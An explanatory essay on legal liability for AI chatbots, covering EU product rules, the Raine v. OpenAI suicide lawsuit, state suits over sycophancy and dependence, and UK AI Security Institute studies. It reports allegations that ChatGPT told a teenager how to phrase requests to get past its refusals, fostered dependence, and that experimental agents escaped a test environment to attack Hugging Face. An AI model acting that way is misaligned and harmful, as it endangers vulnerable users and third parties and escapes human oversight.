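| Courts consider how people could reasonably be expected to use the product, including misuse that isn't unreasonable in the circumstances | A maker may be liable when a user's attention lapses or a child behaves like a child |
| Warnings can't make a defective product safe, and no contract can exclude liability to the injured person | Telling users to check every answer isn't a defence by itself |
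| Damage includes medically recognised psychological harm and the loss of data that isn't used for work | Someone whose agent deletes family photographs might claim, but a company like PocketOS could not |
| Makers remain liable for defects that their own updates introduce | A company can't escape liability because the original version was safe |
| Courts may presume a defect or a causal link if one is likely and technical complexity makes proof too difficult | A claimant may not have to explain how a model produced its answer |

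Under the directive, a maker still owes the injured person full compensation if a hacker exploits a defect, but a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault. The maker therefore gains more in court by showing that the victim misused the product than by showing that a hacker attacked it.

Harm from bad advice may be the hardest to fit into these rules, because information itself isn't a product under the directive. An Austrian newspaper columnist recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the newspaper wasn't a defective product, because the advice was unrelated to the printed paper as an object.

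A chatbot company could use the same argument against the man with the sore back if he took ibuprofen on its chatbot's advice and suffered a bleed. He could reply that recommending painkillers without asking about other medicines is a design flaw in the software, whereas the newspaper's paper and ink were not defective. His argument seems stronger, but the court has not yet settled the question for chatbots.

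### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they allege that ChatGPT isolated him from his family and became his "suicide coach".

Fortune (2025) reports that he first used ChatGPT for homework and other everyday tasks, and later talked to it about his mental health. The family alleges that it sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not, and that it gave him information that helped him plan his death. OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm content. The family argues that the company could therefore have detected the crisis and intervened.

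The family's claims include wrongful death, failure to warn and defective design. For the design claim, they argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, a test described in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). This claim is about the product, and they don't have to prove that anyone at OpenAI meant harm.

In November 2025, responding to a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It pointed to suicidal thoughts that he had reported having for years before he used ChatGPT, according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. OpenAI also argued that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. To the extent that the death had any legally attributable cause, the company blamed his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or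 improper use", according to the filing, as quoted by Futurism.

OpenAI relied partly on its terms of service. TechSpot reports that the company said these prohibit users from seeking advice about self-harm and tell them not to treat ChatGPT's output as their only source of facts. The terms also required users under 18 to have a parent's permission. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI added that the family had quoted selectively from the chats and said it had given the court the transcripts for context.

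### Whether getting round a refusal is misuse

He got past some of ChatGPT's refusals, which OpenAI considers a breach of its rules. The family alleges that ChatGPT itself indicated how he could present his requests so that it would answer. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that OpenAI was blaming a teenager for using the chatbot the way it was built to work.

Someone who deliberately gets round a refusal isn't strictly a benign user, but that doesn't settle whether the maker is liable. California's standard jury instructions make misuse a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the maker couldn't reasonably have foreseen it, and it should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm. This makes "unforeseeable" the most important word in OpenAI's list. Lesser fault by the user can reduce damages but doesn't end the case.

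The argument that the user breached the terms is also the hardest to defend. OpenAI prohibited requests for advice about self-harm, which suggests it expected some users to make them. It also built systems to detect such messages, and those systems flagged hundreds of this user's messages. If a court accepted the breach as a complete defense, a company could escape responsibility for a foreseeable danger by writing a rule against it. The contract is also a weak basis for blaming a 16-year-old, because California lets minors cancel most contracts.

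OpenAI has better arguments than the one based on its terms of service. A company can foresee that some people will get around its safeguards and still be unable to stop them all, and a jury might decide that ChatGPT's refusals and referrals were reasonable precautions. The family also has to prove that ChatGPT contributed to the death, and the evidence on whether chatbots cause such harm is disputed.

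In October 2025, the family added an allegation that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its safeguards. They say that in 2024 the company replaced an instruction to refuse conversations about self-harm with guidance to keep talking and offer support. Some clinicians would see merit in that change, because people in distress can react badly to an abrupt refusal. But that doesn't justify supplying dangerous information, which a chatbot can withhold while continuing the conversation.

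No court appears to have ruled yet on the misuse defence. On 30 January 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI, including this one, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). In a coordinated proceeding, one judge handles the questions the cases share, but each family keeps its own claim. By 1 December there were 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

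An earlier case against Character.AI is somewhat encouraging for the families. The judge let most of the claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's output. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed, a distinction close to the one in the horseradish case. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided who was responsible.

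### What the states allege about ordinary use

State attorneys general have instead focused on what OpenAI told the public. Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) describes advertisements that presented ChatGPT as a help with farming, car repairs and health care, and alleges that they didn't mention that it can be wrong.

Florida's legal claims cover both permitted and prohibited uses of ChatGPT. The state alleges that ChatGPT is unsafe "when used as intended or in a manner reasonably foreseen" by OpenAI, and that the company should also have warned people about the dangers of unintended uses. It argues that people having an ordinary conversation wouldn't expect a chatbot to make unprompted suggestions about self-harm, or expect teenagers to become addicted to it.

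Under Florida's consumer law, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. That test focuses on the company's statements, so a user's breach of the terms matters less than it would in a claim over a single death. Civil penalties can reach $10,000 for each wilful violation. If a court counted one violation for each of 10,000 users, the maximum would be $100 million.

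On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in them (*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. They also allege that it falsely presented ChatGPT as trustworthy and reliable.

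Many of the alleged harms can occur without an attacker, including dangerous medical advice, poor tax advice, reinforced delusions and weaker critical thinking. The states cite ChatGPT's sycophancy and its imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users into depending on the chatbot. They also allege that some safeguards are easy to bypass and that ChatGPT has helped people plan violence, so the suits aren't only about benign users.

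The states suing OpenAI want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). In Opsahl's *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (2026), Kansas Attorney General Kris Kobach said it would be foolish to wait for Congress, where most of the more than 150 AI bills hadn't had a committee vote.

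At the same event, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted Altman as saying the world should "accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". She said the attorneys general refuse to do so. Every widely used product injures somebody, so the states can't reasonably demand a chatbot that never causes harm. But a company that accepts some harm should be able to say how much, who bears it and what it did to prevent it.

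In a statement quoted in Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take a break, though no system can be perfect. It also asked for industry-wide policies. The company had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. These measures address part of the complaint about children, but they don't help an adult who receives bad medical advice.

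Texas filed a similar suit on 23 October. California's later case concerns a security breach instead. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that experimental OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing dangerous models without adequate containment or oversight. It doesn't allege that OpenAI ordered the attack. Under this argument, a company can be responsible for foreseeable harm caused by its agents as well as its users.

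### Whether official bodies look mainly for attackers

The attorneys general have shown strong interest in ordinary use. In June 2026, 42 states subpoenaed OpenAI for records on sycophancy, how it keeps users engaged, and its treatment of children and older people, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. But lawsuits mostly follow harm that has already happened, and the government bodies that test AI models before release have focused more on attackers.

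Britain made that emphasis explicit in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also created a team to work with the Home Office on studying criminal misuse, and said the institute would not focus on freedom of speech.

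Kyle said the institute's work wouldn't change, but critics doubted it. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation that studies the social effects of AI, was concerned that the narrower remit excluded bias and could leave many harms to people and society unaddressed. In June 2025, the United States dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and gave priority to the risks of cyberattacks and of biological and chemical weapons.

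The British institute has nevertheless studied benign users. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 described a survey in which about a third of UK adults had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the previous year, and 4 per cent did so daily. The institute also examined an online community for users of AI companions. When the companion service failed, members posted more negative messages, and some described withdrawal symptoms such as anxiety and restlessness.

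In *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (2025), Lennart Luettgau and other researchers at the institute also ran an experiment with 2,302 people in Britain. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75 per cent later reported following its advice, but it brought no lasting improvement in well-being compared with a conversation about hobbies. Advice that most people follow could do widespread damage if it were wrong, although the researchers found that GPT-4o's advice rarely broke good safety practice.

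Hannah Rose Kirk and others at the institute tested dependence more directly in trials with 3,532 people. They adjusted a model's inner workings to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less, but became more attached to them and more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future. A month of frequent use brought no measurable benefit to their mental or social health.

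This research weakens the fear that the institute would abandon ordinary users, but it doesn't show that the institute gives their interests equal weight. The institute's published tests of new models still deal largely with hacking, biology, chemistry and the strength of safeguards. It also has no legal power to stop a release, so even if it clearly found that a new chatbot made people dependent, the company would decide whether to release it.
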